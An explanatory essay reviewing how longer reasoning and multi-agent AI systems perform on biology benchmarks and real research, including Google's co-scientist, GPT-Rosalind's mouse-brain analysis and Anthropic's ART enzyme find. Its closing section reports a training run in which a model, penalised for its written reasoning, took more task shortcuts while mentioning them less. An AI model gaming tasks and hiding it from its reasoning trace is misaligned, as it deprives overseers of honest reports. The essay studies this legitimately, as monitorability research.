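### Zooming in, using software and reading raw data

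One remedy is to let the model crop an image and zoom in. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) cites earlier benchmarks on which cropping and zooming improved visual reasoning. They didn't fully fix the failures on the paper's own questions, which test what people grasp from a picture without working through steps. A closer view helps more when a detail is too small to see than when the model misunderstands what it is looking at.

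Biologists have specialised programs for measuring images. *BIABench* (2026) tests whether agents can use them, with 16 tasks taken from published studies. An agent might use Cellpose or StarDist to outline cells, or TrackMate to follow moving objects. One of the hard tasks is to track bacteria through 800 frames of video. The agent doesn't have to count by eye with such software, but it does have to choose a suitable program, set it up and check that the outlines match the cells. Longer reasoning seems more likely to help with those decisions than with looking at the picture again, but this needs testing at several levels of reasoning effort.

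Routine laboratory data are also messier than the images in most benchmarks. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine wet-lab tasks in which an agent interprets raw experimental data. OpenAI built it because everyday work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Benchmarks that use charts and images chosen for scientific papers may miss these problems.

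The distinction matters because someone has already picked the clearest gel for a published figure, cropped it and labelled the lanes. A raw image may have a smeared lane or a control that didn't work, and the right answer may be that the experiment failed. Longer reasoning could help a model notice that the control contradicts the result. It could also lead the model to explain the contradiction away, much as some models' reasoning led them to accept false facts in the tests by Zhao and colleagues.

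OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra does better than GPT-5.6 Sol on BioBasicsBench. This compares two different models, so it doesn't show what longer reasoning contributes.

### Reasoning from published experiments

There is one direct comparison of the same model with and without reasoning on experimental evidence in biology, in *BABE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Its questions, written in sets of three from research papers, cover 12 subfields and require a model to combine the figures with background knowledge. One set concerns an enzyme complex that cuts RNA and leaves ends with a particular chemistry. The model first chooses which of three other enzymes could rejoin those ends. It then reads a chart to rank five sites by how often the complex cuts there, and finally picks the two guide molecules that should best restore a protein.

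Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 41.9 out of 100 with thinking on and 31.7 with it off. Chance variation between runs probably doesn't explain the gap, because the model's average with thinking on stayed between 41.9 and 43.2 whether Zhou and colleagues used one, two, four or eight runs. So reasoning can help at least this model with this kind of question. But the comparison has only two settings, so it can't show whether longer reasoning would have helped more.

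It also can't show which part of the task improved. The model may have read the figures more accurately, or read them just as badly but reasoned better about the rest. Replacing each figure with an accurate written description would help separate these explanations. If thinking still added 10 points, most of the benefit would come from better reasoning.

Thinking added 8 points on question sets that Zhou and colleagues labelled as strongly linked and 12 on weakly linked ones. One might expect the opposite if later questions in strongly linked sets depend more on earlier answers. However, the difference is hard to interpret because the paper also describes the label as how directly a question tests the main idea of its source.

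As on GPQA, repeated attempts appear to help a lot on BABE when the best one is chosen using the answer key. GPT-5.1 at high effort scored 52.3 on one run and averaged 55.1 over eight runs, but scored 76.0 when Zhou and colleagues took the best of the eight. They conclude that even the best models need four to six attempts, but a scientist without the key could not rely on repeated attempts in this way.

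The researchers also compared the reasoning of the two best and two worst models. The best models spent more of their steps on what the researchers call deep reasoning, and the worst spent more on reconsidering earlier thoughts. This fits the earlier evidence that repeated revision rarely helps, but the support is weak, since weaker models may reconsider more often simply because they are stuck.

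*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,912 tasks, varied the tools instead of the reasoning effort. For about 100 figures and 100 tables, the benchmark poses the same kind of question in three ways. The model receives the image alone, receives the whole paper, or has to find the paper itself. Accuracy fell at each step. Laurent and colleagues were impressed by how well the models read a figure given to them directly, so finding the right published figure can be a bigger obstacle than reading it.

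Web search and the ability to run code helped a lot on some tasks. Search improved answers about papers, patents and clinical trials. Tools, probably code, raised scores on DNA sequence and cloning tasks so much that the differences between models nearly disappeared. They helped less when a model had to find a precise entry in a specialised database or a paper's supplementary files. Laurent and colleagues don't report a comparison of effort levels, but they argue that better reasoning alone won't fix these retrieval problems. If a model can't open the right record, longer reasoning won't supply the missing information.

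Attached files also cause trouble in broader research tasks. *LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, presents 750 tasks written by experts. The tasks represent work such as reconciling conflicting results and deciding what to do next, according to OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026). Graders score each answer against about 25 criteria, and an answer passes if it earns at least 70% of the credit. LabCritics' review of the benchmark, also titled *LifeSciBench*, gives these pass rates.

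| Model | Text only (%) | With figures or files (%) | All tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29.9 | 21.9 | 25.7 |
| GPT-Rosalind | 45.1 | 28.1 | 36.1 |

GPT-Rosalind gained 15 points over GPT-5.5 on text-only tasks but only 6 on tasks with attachments. The attachments include long sequence files and web links as well as images, so misread images explain only part of the smaller gain. The two groups also contain different tasks, and those with attachments may be harder for other reasons. A cleaner test would present the same task once with its figure and once with a written description of the figure. None of these scores measure the effect of changing a model's reasoning effort.

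GPT-Rosalind also had trouble turning evidence into a decision. On 109 tasks, it rarely passed but earned at least half the credit. LabCritics explains that in these cases the model often found relevant evidence but then missed a key constraint or didn't connect its reasoning to a usable decision. Its pass rate on designing experiments and making predictions was 30.7%.

### Choosing the next experiment

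Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested such decisions directly in *LabBench*, a benchmark from the company Gamow Labs that is unrelated to LABBench2. It has 20 tasks built from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. In each task, the agent has to commit to a next step using the records that existed when the laboratory had to decide. Graders then check its answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

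| Agent | Criteria passed (%) | 95% interval | Median minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.8 | 34–48 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40.5 | 33–49 | 35 |
| Grok 4.7 | 29.6 | 23–37 | 14 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 28.2 | 23–34 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.4 | 13–24 | 13 |

The agents were much better at interpreting past experiments than at choosing new ones. They passed 47% of the criteria that required identifying what something was, and 21% of those that required choosing, committing or ranking. No agent passed any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. Claude Opus 5.5 did best on the 70 criteria about experiment design, passing 9%, and GPT-6 Astra passed 3%.

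The laboratory's decision is an imperfect answer key, because another experiment might have been just as sensible. Of the 406 criteria, 182 were not passed by any agent, which could mean that the tasks are hard or that some criteria are unreasonable. Gamow Labs ran a small experiment to check this, but it sells this kind of data and so has an interest in showing that models need it.

### What the one-sentence hints revealed

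Reilly and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on five central decisions that every agent had got wrong. They added one sentence to each task, pointing the model towards evidence it already had without stating the answer. The model then made the right decision in all five.

One task involved four treatments that kill cells. One of them strongly activated NF-κB, a signalling pathway, within 15 minutes, but no experiment had tested whether that signal caused the deaths. Four of the five agents designed a suitable test but ranked it second. Like the agents in GeneBench-Pro that noticed an oddity without changing their method, they found the important point but didn't act on it. With the hint to rank first whichever experiment could distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanies the effect, Astra's score rose from 20% to 75%.

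Another task was to choose the conditions for cutting DNA into fragments before sequencing. One condition gave fragments that peaked at 210 letters and tailed off cleanly. The other peaked at 238 but left a broad shoulder of much longer, uncut DNA. All five agents chose the condition with the larger peak, while the laboratory had chosen the cleaner one. With the hint to judge the whole size distribution, Astra chose the same condition as the laboratory, but its total score rose only from 35% to 40%.

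Each hinted task ran only once, with no second run without the hint for comparison. Luck is still an unlikely explanation, because if Astra had a 20% chance of getting each decision right on a second try, it would get all five right about 0.03% of the time. The results are therefore good evidence that Astra had the knowledge these decisions required, and so that the decisions were compute-limited.

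That doesn't mean Astra would have reached the right decisions by reasoning for longer. The person who wrote each hint knew the right decision and so knew which evidence mattered. Picking out that evidence is a large part of the judgment the task is meant to test. Telling an agent to look for the experiment that separates a cause from a bystander, for example, comes close to giving it the rule for ranking the experiments.

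A more useful experiment would add the same general question to every task, such as "Which result would most clearly disprove the leading explanation?" A scientist could ask this without knowing the answer. Running the experiment at several effort levels would also show whether longer reasoning leads an agent to ask the question unprompted.

### Why minutes are weak evidence about reasoning

Claude Opus 5.5's extra half hour on LabBench is weak evidence that longer reasoning doesn't help, because the time includes running code and using tools and depends on how fast each company's servers produce text. Producing 60,000 tokens takes five minutes at 200 tokens a second and about 35 minutes at 29 tokens a second. Each agent also ran in its own company's software, which may divide the work differently.

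Counting tokens would help, but comparing two models would still be a misleading way to judge the effect of longer reasoning. On Kelly and colleagues' everyday questions, Opus at its highest effort averaged 5,162 reasoning tokens and got 91.2% right on a single try, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 382 and got 96.8%. But companies count tokens differently, and neither model did better by reasoning less. At low effort, Opus's accuracy fell to 89.3% and Astra's to 96.1%, though both drops are within the margin of error.

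LabBench has no such comparison because each agent ran only once per task, so its results don't show what Opus would have scored in five minutes or Astra in 35 minutes.

### Predicting the result of an experiment

Someone choosing between experiments also wants to know how each is likely to turn out. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, an internal test of how well a model predicts experimental results. Seven academics supplied 21 results from experiments they had run in 2025 or 2026 but not yet made public. The model receives the background and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis.

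Because the results are unpublished, the model can't have read them in training or find them online. But there are so few results that only a very large effect of reasoning effort could be distinguished from chance variation. A model that got 15 of 21 results right, for example, would have an accuracy of 71%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 86%.

More test-time compute may improve a model's estimate when known biology makes one outcome more likely than another. But if nobody has measured whether two proteins bind, the best it can do may be to give a probability that reflects its uncertainty.

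Longer reasoning could make that probability worse if it mainly makes the model more confident. A standard score for forecasts squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a supported hypothesis as 1 and an unsupported one as 0, so lower scores are better. Suppose that experiments support 70% of the hypotheses. A model that always gives 70% would average 0.21, while one that always gives 90% would average 0.25, the same as always giving 50%. A test of reasoning effort on Bio-Probe should therefore track the model's confidence as well as how often it favors the more likely outcome.

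## Long reasoning in actual biological research

In open-ended research, a scientist may face thousands of possible explanations with no known answer to check them against. Developers now build systems of many AI agents for such problems. The agents divide up the search, propose hypotheses, criticise and rank them, and pass a few to people or laboratories. Stanford's Virtual Biotech, for example, has a chief-scientist agent that organises thousands of other agents into teams, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery*.

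These systems use a lot of test-time compute, but most of it goes into parallel scaling, so the choice among the results is very important. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that generating and scoring huge numbers of candidates has worked well in mathematics, where checking each one takes almost no time or money. In biology, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, told Scientific American that designing the best experiment is a "hard-hard problem", because a good design is hard both to produce and to verify. Most research systems therefore let a language model decide which ideas to test.

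### How Google's AI co-scientist ranks hypotheses

Google introduced its AI co-scientist in February 2025. It is a group of agents that all run on the Gemini 2.0 model, and it improves its ideas partly by arguing with itself, as AACR's *Agentic AI Brings Bots to the Bench* describes. Suppose a scientist asks it which existing drugs might work against a type of leukaemia. The system then goes through these steps:

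1. A supervisor agent turns the request into a plan and assigns tasks to the other agents.
2. Generation agents search the literature and propose hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate between experts.
3. Reflection agents review each hypothesis for correctness and novelty. In the most thorough reviews, they break it into its assumptions and check them one by one.
4. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs and picks a winner each time. It decides between top-ranked hypotheses through a longer simulated debate.
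5. Evolution agents combine, simplify or extend the best hypotheses. The results enter the tournament as new competitors.
6. A meta-review agent looks for criticisms that keep recurring and adds them to the other agents' instructions for the next round. It also writes the final overview for the scientist.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, a system from chess. Each hypothesis starts at 1,200 points and takes points from those it beats. In the standard formula,

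probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400)).

A hypothesis rated 1,400 should therefore beat one rated 1,200 about 76% of the time. If it loses, its rating falls by more than it would have risen with a win. Here a language model decides which hypothesis wins, whereas in chess the rules determine the winner.

### Whether more compute produced better hypotheses

Google's researchers measured how the quality of their AI system's hypotheses changed with compute, but the system rated the hypotheses itself. Across 203 research goals, hypotheses from later in a run had higher Elo ratings than earlier ones, and the ratings were still rising at the end.

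This shows that the ranking agent preferred the later hypotheses. It is weaker evidence that they were better, because the system had written many of them in response to criticisms from the same model that the ranking agent runs on. A student who rewrites an essay after reading the teacher's comments will probably get a higher mark from that teacher, even if the argument is no sounder.

The researchers tested the ratings on GPQA Diamond, where the right answers are known. Higher-rated answers were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. The ranking agent can therefore recognise good answers to exam questions. Judging new hypotheses is harder, because a wrong exam answer often contains a mistake a careful reader could find, while a false hypothesis about leukaemia may be reasonable given everything published so far.

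Human experts judged a much smaller sample of 11 research goals and, on average, preferred the co-scientist's output to that of several other models. But they compared finished outputs, so their ratings don't show whether quality rose as the system ran for longer. The other models also differed from the co-scientist in more than the amount of compute.

### Laboratory tests of the co-scientist's ideas

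Google's collaborators tested some of the co-scientist's ideas in the lab. For acute myeloid leukaemia, it suggested drugs already developed for other purposes, and experts helped choose which to test. Several of these drugs slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in a dish. In another project, it suggested drug targets, and drugs aimed at some of them reduced signs of scarring in lab-grown human liver tissue. These results are real but early confirmation, since many drugs that work on cells in a dish fail in patients.

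The laboratory tests also can't show how much the ranking contributed, because they included only candidates that the system had rated highly and that experts also found promising. To measure this, the laboratories would have needed to test some low-ranked candidates too.

The best-known test concerned pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria by packing themselves into virus-like particles. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had found, in unpublished experiments, how one family of these elements had reached so many bacterial species. The elements attach themselves to tails from different phages, and each kind of tail lets them enter different bacteria. The co-scientist ranked this explanation first after two days.

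The co-scientist couldn't have read the unpublished result, but a large part of it was already in the literature. The same team had reported in 2023 that these elements take tails from phages. The co-scientist still had to connect that finding to the question of how the elements reach new species. The question was largely compute-limited, and the researchers had chosen it knowing that it had an answer.

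Other systems have had similar successes. In a commentary on two papers about AI research systems, one of them called Robin, Elemento argues that the confirmed hypotheses in both papers mostly recombine facts from the literature, such as known drug mechanisms. Clinical Laboratory International's account of the commentary quotes no claim of entirely new biology. Recombination is what one would expect from a system that relies mainly on published papers for information, but it can still be very useful, since no human could read all the papers that might be relevant to a disease.

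### Biomni and its toolbox

Stanford's Biomni relies more on tools than on debate. Its developers had an agent go through tens of thousands of publications in 25 biomedical fields and collect the software, databases and protocols that researchers use. Given a task, Biomni can choose from this collection, write code to run an analysis and continue from the result.

*A Research Agent for All Biology* reports tests of an AI agent on DNA cloning and other tasks. The agent's cloning protocols scored about 4.5 out of 5, matching those of human experts and scoring well above those of Claude 4 Sonnet working alone. A laboratory also used one of the agent's protocols to produce the intended DNA sequence.

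That result confirms that the protocol works, which is useful, but it doesn't test a new idea about biology. A cloning task has a definite goal, and sequencing the product shows whether the protocol achieved it.

The comparison with Claude alone mainly shows the value of tools and instructions for using them, much like the cloning results on LABBench2. It doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning.

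### Searching data from millions of brain cells

The agents in the examples above worked mostly from published knowledge, but agents can also look for explanations in new experimental data. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* announced such a project with the company PerturbAI and Scripps Research, a California research institute.

The data came from earlier laboratory work by Shi, Korshunova and colleagues (2026), described in *Genome-scale functional mapping of the mammalian whole brain with in vivo Perturb-seq*. They used CRISPR to disrupt 1,947 disease-associated genes in mouse brains, with different genes disrupted in different cells of the same brain, and measured gene activity in more than 7.7 million cells. The cells came from 74 mice, according to Orelli (2026) in *PerturbAI emerges from stealth with an atlas full of data*.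 Such experiments are easier in a dish, but the Luo Lab explains that cells in an intact brain interact in ways that matter for disease.

Because the researchers disrupted the genes directly, the data can show that losing a gene changes the activity of other genes, but not why. The agents' job was to suggest explanations.

EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) reports that 1,946 agents running GPT-Rosalind analyzed the mouse-brain data. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (2026) that separate agents examined the cells' responses and searched the literature for related findings. The system then combined their work into a map that links genes, cell responses, earlier studies and possible mechanisms. Scientists can search the map for leads worth following up.

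One lead concerns *Dctn1*, a gene whose human version is linked to Perry syndrome, a rare disease that damages the brain. When the researchers disrupted *Dctn1*, genes involved in making cholesterol became more active. The agents proposed that faulty cholesterol transport might be involved. This is plausible because *Dctn1* helps cells move cargo internally, and a cell that can't deliver cholesterol to the right place might make more. A laboratory could test the idea by checking where cholesterol collects in neurons without a working copy of the gene.

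No such test has yet confirmed any of the leads. The project's laboratory work produced the data, but the explanations remain hypotheses. Sarah Teichmann, a stem cell scientist at Cambridge, said AI could help researchers "turn unexpected observations into new questions to test", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026).

The whole analysis took 32 minutes. The researchers estimate that a person would need several months to a year, but they based this on assumed rather than measured reading times. Running the 1,946 agents in parallel shortened the analysis but did not reduce the compute it used. If all of them had been busy throughout, they would have worked for about 1,040 hours in total, so a single agent working at the same speed would have needed about 43 days.

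Experts compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which came from the many-agent system and which from a single agent. They rated the reports on criteria such as novelty, supporting evidence and priority for further research. In 60 judgments, they preferred the many-agent report 45 times and the single-agent report 10 times, with 5 ties.

This is fairly good evidence that experts preferred the many-agent reports. If all 60 judgments were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 75% preference would be about 63% to 84%. But several experts judged each pair and would often have agreed for the same reasons. If they always agreed, there would be only 20 independent judgments, and the interval would widen to about 53% to 89%.

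An explanation that experts prefer can still be wrong. In the largest workload, the many-agent system cited more than 700 sources and the single agent cited 11. If the reports in the comparison differed similarly, some experts may have favoured the one that looked more thorough. More references could also mean better evidence, but someone would have to check whether the cited papers support the explanation.

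The comparison also can't separate the effect of dividing the work among agents from the effect of doing more work, because the many-agent system used far more compute in total. A single agent with the same total number of tokens would be a better control. It might do worse, for instance because its context would fill up with details about hundreds of unrelated genes, and that would be evidence that dividing the work helps.

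### A CRISPR-like system in virus DNA

Anthropic's agents searched a much larger collection of data. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) announced the first results from Anthropic's new biology laboratory. The laboratory's scientists had asked Claude to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use these enzymes to defend themselves against viruses.

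In the search described in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026), agents running on Claude Mythos 5 had access to a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. For each task, one agent planned and did the work and another reviewed it. Agents could also open new tasks when they found something interesting. They worked for 21.5 hours without human input and used 215.6 million tokens across 949 sessions, or about 227,000 tokens per session.

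The agents found about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases and scored 3,564 families of proteins that might work alongside them. They then sent 19 reports to people for review.

The discovery Anthropic announced came from a detour in an agent's work. While reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, the agent wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing a report. By contrast, many agents on GeneBench-Pro noticed something odd but carried on with their original plan.

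Anthropic calls the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It occurs in phage DNA and consists of the enzyme, a neighbouring gene and a row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats. CRISPR systems have a similar row of repeats, but ART has none of the *cas* genes found near those repeats in CRISPR.

Anthropic's scientists then found in laboratory tests that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from one phage, these made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. A virus with a small genome is unlikely to make so much of something useless, so the RNAs probably have a function. But the scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs, and nobody knows what the system is for.

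### The dispute over the discovery

Anthropic said that Claude found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". That fairly describes the 21.5-hour search, but people chose the kind of enzyme and wrote the brief beforehand, and they reviewed the reports and did the experiments afterwards. The same team also works on training Claude in biology.

Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, called the work a major advance because the AI did most of it on its own. Some biologists objected to calling it a discovery, and Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) summarises their arguments, as reported by MIT Technology Review. One biologist wrote in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The chief executive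 of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post.

The history of CRISPR supports this objection. Scientists first described its repeats in 1987, but it took about 20 years to show that the system protects bacteria from viruses, and several more to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic itself compares ART to the early observation of CRISPR repeats. Nobody could have known from the repeats alone that they would turn out to be important, and many unusual patterns in DNA never lead to anything comparable.

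The objection is less convincing as a criticism of the agents' work. Finding a promising pattern among 1.9 billion protein clusters is useful even if the next step is harder, and the agents seem to have done the part that can be done on a computer well.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen raised a different objection, saying that his team had already discovered this pattern. He had often discussed his work with Claude and wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned about the pattern from those conversations. Anthropic denies this, but Mestre has stopped using Claude.

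This affects both who gets the credit and what the search shows about AI. An earlier discovery by Mestre's team would weaken Anthropic's claim to be first, but the search would be just as impressive if the agents found the pattern independently. If the model had somehow learned about the pattern beforehand, the search would be much weaker evidence that agents can find new things in raw data.

Even if the agents worked independently, one successful search doesn't show how much long reasoning contributed. Anthropic would need to run the same search several times with different amounts of compute and count how often the agents found ART or something equally interesting. It could also compare the agents with ordinary software. Programs for detecting CRISPR repeats have long existed, and running one on the DNA next to every reverse transcriptase gene might have found the same pattern. A biologist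 would have had to think of doing that, though, and the agent noticed the repeats without anyone telling it to look for them.

### Why the most convincing hypothesis may be wrong

All these systems produce many more hypotheses than a laboratory can test. Even if a model ranks them fairly accurately, most of the ones it selects can be false. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10 are true, and it selects 80% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. The laboratory will then test 8 true hypotheses and about 50 false ones, so good experiments will support only about one in seven.

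That could still be a very good result, since testing ideas at random would succeed only once in a hundred tries. But a scientist who saw only the approved hypotheses, each with a persuasive explanation and references, might expect most of them to be true.

Producing more hypotheses makes the best-looking one more misleading. Suppose a hypothesis's score is the sum of its real quality and its persuasiveness, which are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

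| Number of hypotheses | Average score of the winner | Average real quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

As the search grows, the winner's quality improves only half as fast as its score, and the other half of the score's increase comes from persuasiveness. If persuasiveness varied more than quality, it would account for an even larger share of the increase. The rising Elo ratings of Google's co-scientist could also reflect both quality and persuasiveness, and only an independent measure of quality could show how much each contributes.

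A similar problem arises when agents analyse the same data in different ways. *Verifiable Agentic Science on Public Infrastructure* describes 30 agents, ten each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that planned a new analysis of a published study of bacterial RNA. They produced 18 different workflows, and 29 of the 30 plans differed from the published one. The plans still had 11 different designs when compared only on the steps that affect the results.

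Someone who ran all 11 analyses and kept only the most striking result could easily mistake chance for a real effect. If each analysis had a 5% chance of a false positive and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%. The real figure would be lower because the analyses all use the same data. Running many analyses is useful if the scientist reports all of them, since a result that appears in most designs is more trustworthy than one that appears in a single design.

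Public reports of successes are also selected, since a company can try its system on many problems and announce the one that worked best. Readers then can't tell a system that succeeds half the time from one that succeeded once in fifty tries. Zitnik acknowledges that laboratories have confirmed several findings from AI scientists, but calls the evidence for the full cycle of hypothesis, experiment and revision "still often anecdotal".

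Anthropic's work on protein binders gives a clearer idea of the success rate. Binders are small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports that Claude models succeeded on 14 of 15 targets. Two outside companies made and tested the designs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Instruments can measure how tightly a protein binds, so researchers don't have to judge a design by how convincing it looks.

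Some systems also use such measurements during the search. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* describes agents connected to laboratory robots. The agents propose molecules, the robots test them, and the agents use the results to choose the next ones. The tests give the agents information they could not get by reasoning longer about the literature. This approach works best when a test is fast and gives a clear number. It would be much harder to use for finding the function of ART or the cause of a brain disease.

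Laboratories could also check the rankings. Instead of testing only the top 20 hypotheses, they could test the top ten and ten chosen at random from the rest, without telling the experimenters which were which. If both groups contained about the same number of correct hypotheses, the ranking would have added little. Some experiments would go to lower-ranked hypotheses, but the comparison would show whether the ranking was worth the compute.

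### Separating reasoning from tools and organisation

The tools and instructions given to a model can greatly affect its performance, even when the model itself stays the same. Scale AI found that changing only the setup raised some agents' scores by as much as 17 points on DrugDiscoveryBench, a test of early drug research. The company concluded that most of what would improve the agents' performance lies outside the model. A research system may therefore outperform an ordinary chatbot because it has better access to databases or software, rather than because it reasons for longer.

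*An atlas of transcription factor cooperation* reports a more careful comparison. Transcription factors are proteins that switch genes on or off, and the task was to explain why the DNA pattern recognised by one of them predicted where another would bind. The researchers compared ARES, a system that directs an investigation through repeated steps, with a single agent running GPT-5.5 at medium effort. Both received the same 50 findings to explain, starting prompt, data and coding environment. The prompt did not hint at the kinds of explanation the researchers expected.

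This rules out differences in the data and the software, but ARES may still use more compute because it keeps directing the investigation after a single agent would have stopped. Running the single agent at maximum effort, or several times with the same total number of tokens, would help show how much of the benefit comes from the organisation rather than from extra work. The brain-cell project and the search for ART could use the same control. Laboratories would then need to test a sample of the leads from each version, since experts' preferences can't show which version was right more often.

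## Checking a long chain of reasoning

Laboratories can test only a few of the ideas that AI systems produce, so scientists often have to judge the rest by reading the model's reasoning. They can check whether the final answer is right, whether each step is right, and whether the written reasoning shows how the model reached its answer. A model can pass one of these checks and fail another, and most tests of AI models cover only the final answer.

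### Right answers with wrong steps

The most common mutation behind cystic fibrosis deletes three letters from the protein-coding part of a gene. Suppose a scientist asks a model whether this deletion shifts the reading frame, the way the cell divides the gene into three-letter codons. The model correctly answers that it doesn't, but gives the wrong reason, that the deletion lies outside the coding part. The frame actually stays the same because exactly three letters are missing. A scientist who relied on the model's explanation would expect a normal protein, but the real one lacks an amino acid and misfolds.

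Even if the model gives the correct explanation, it may have recalled the answer from a textbook sentence about this famous mutation and then written an explanation that fits. Every step would be true, but the trace would have low faithfulness because it would not report what produced the answer. The scientist would have learned little about how the model will do on an unfamiliar gene. *Reasoning4Sciences* describes the same problem in mathematics and computer science, where a model can solve a problem despite flawed logic because the solution was in its training data. It can help to ask a follow-up question, such as whether deleting four letters from the coding part of an invented gene shifts the frame, which it does. A model that uses the rule should answer correctly, but one that has only memorized the famous case may not.

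Researchers have found reasoning traces that contain wrong steps but still end in the right answer. MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, marks only the final number and accepts any answer within a wide range of the correct value. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) separately checks the choice of formula, the values the model extracts, the arithmetic and the answer. This revealed several invented facts in one trace that ended in the correct value.

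*Critique of impure reason* (Sim and Chen, 2025), a review of work on medical language models, found remarkably few studies of how the models reach their conclusions. Researchers who do study individual steps may still check the reasoning behind right answers less thoroughly. For *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026), a GPT model labelled the factual errors in each step, and two graduate students reviewed its labels. They reviewed every trace that ended in a wrong answer, but only a sample of 100 questions, or about 400 steps, where the answer was right. This was a sensible use of limited time, but a working scientist is least likely to notice errors in reasoning that ends in a right answer.

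### Why a proof is easier to check than a hypothesis

A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language and have software such as Lean check that every step follows from the ones before. The software can check 10,000 steps as strictly as ten. If the proof passes, nobody has to read the model's reasoning trace or ask whether it was faithful, though people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended.

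No program can check most biological claims in this way. Zitnik describes the feedback that AI systems get from biomedical tests as sparse, delayed and noisy. Laboratories test only a small share of the ideas, and a result may arrive weeks after the model proposed the experiment and still be wrong. Suppose a hypothesis has a 20% chance of being true, and an experiment comes out positive for 80% of true hypotheses and 10% of false ones. A positive result raises the chance to 67%, and a negative one lowers it to 5%. A second, independent positive result would raise it to 94%, but the laboratory would have to pay for the experiment again and wait for the result.

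Testing a prediction also gives only partial information about the reasoning behind it. If the prediction depends on six steps and an experiment contradicts it, any of the six could be wrong, or the experiment could have failed. If the experiment supports the prediction, a step could still be wrong, as in the cystic fibrosis example.

These difficulties vary across biology. Reis-Filho and Chang place protein design close to software because it has fast tests and five decades of measured structures to check against. Tests on whole organisms and patients can take years. It therefore makes sense that some of AI models' clearest laboratory successes so far, including Claude's protein binders, come from protein design.

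Some developers replace part of the slow laboratory testing with computer models. *rbio1* describes training a reasoning model with models of biology as approximate checkers. This is much faster because it requires no new experiments, but the reasoning model can also learn the checker's mistakes. An approximate checker is probably most useful for discarding poor ideas before a laboratory tests the rest.

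### Whether the trace shows what the model did

Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody has a complete record of how a model arrived at an answer. Researchers can more easily measure monitorability, which is how well an overseer can detect a model's relevant behaviour by reading its trace. A trace may leave out most of what the model computed but still include the one fact the overseer needs, for example that a data file wouldn't load and the agent filled the table with placeholder values.

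Training can make such admissions rarer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run in which the model's written reasoning was exposed to a penalty for taking shortcuts. A shortcut here means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. Wording related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of solutions that usually accompany shortcuts became 26% more common.

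If this last figure means that the model took 26% more shortcuts, then there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Someone reading the traces would have found about 89 of the 100 at the start and 80 of the 126 at the end, and might have concluded that the model was behaving better.

In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the written reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the change. The main limitation is that this was a small run and not part of any production model, so the figures don't describe Argon itself. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the result to explain why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. If a company training its own biology agent penalised it for mentioning missing data, the agent might learn to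 stop mentioning the gaps without handling them any better.

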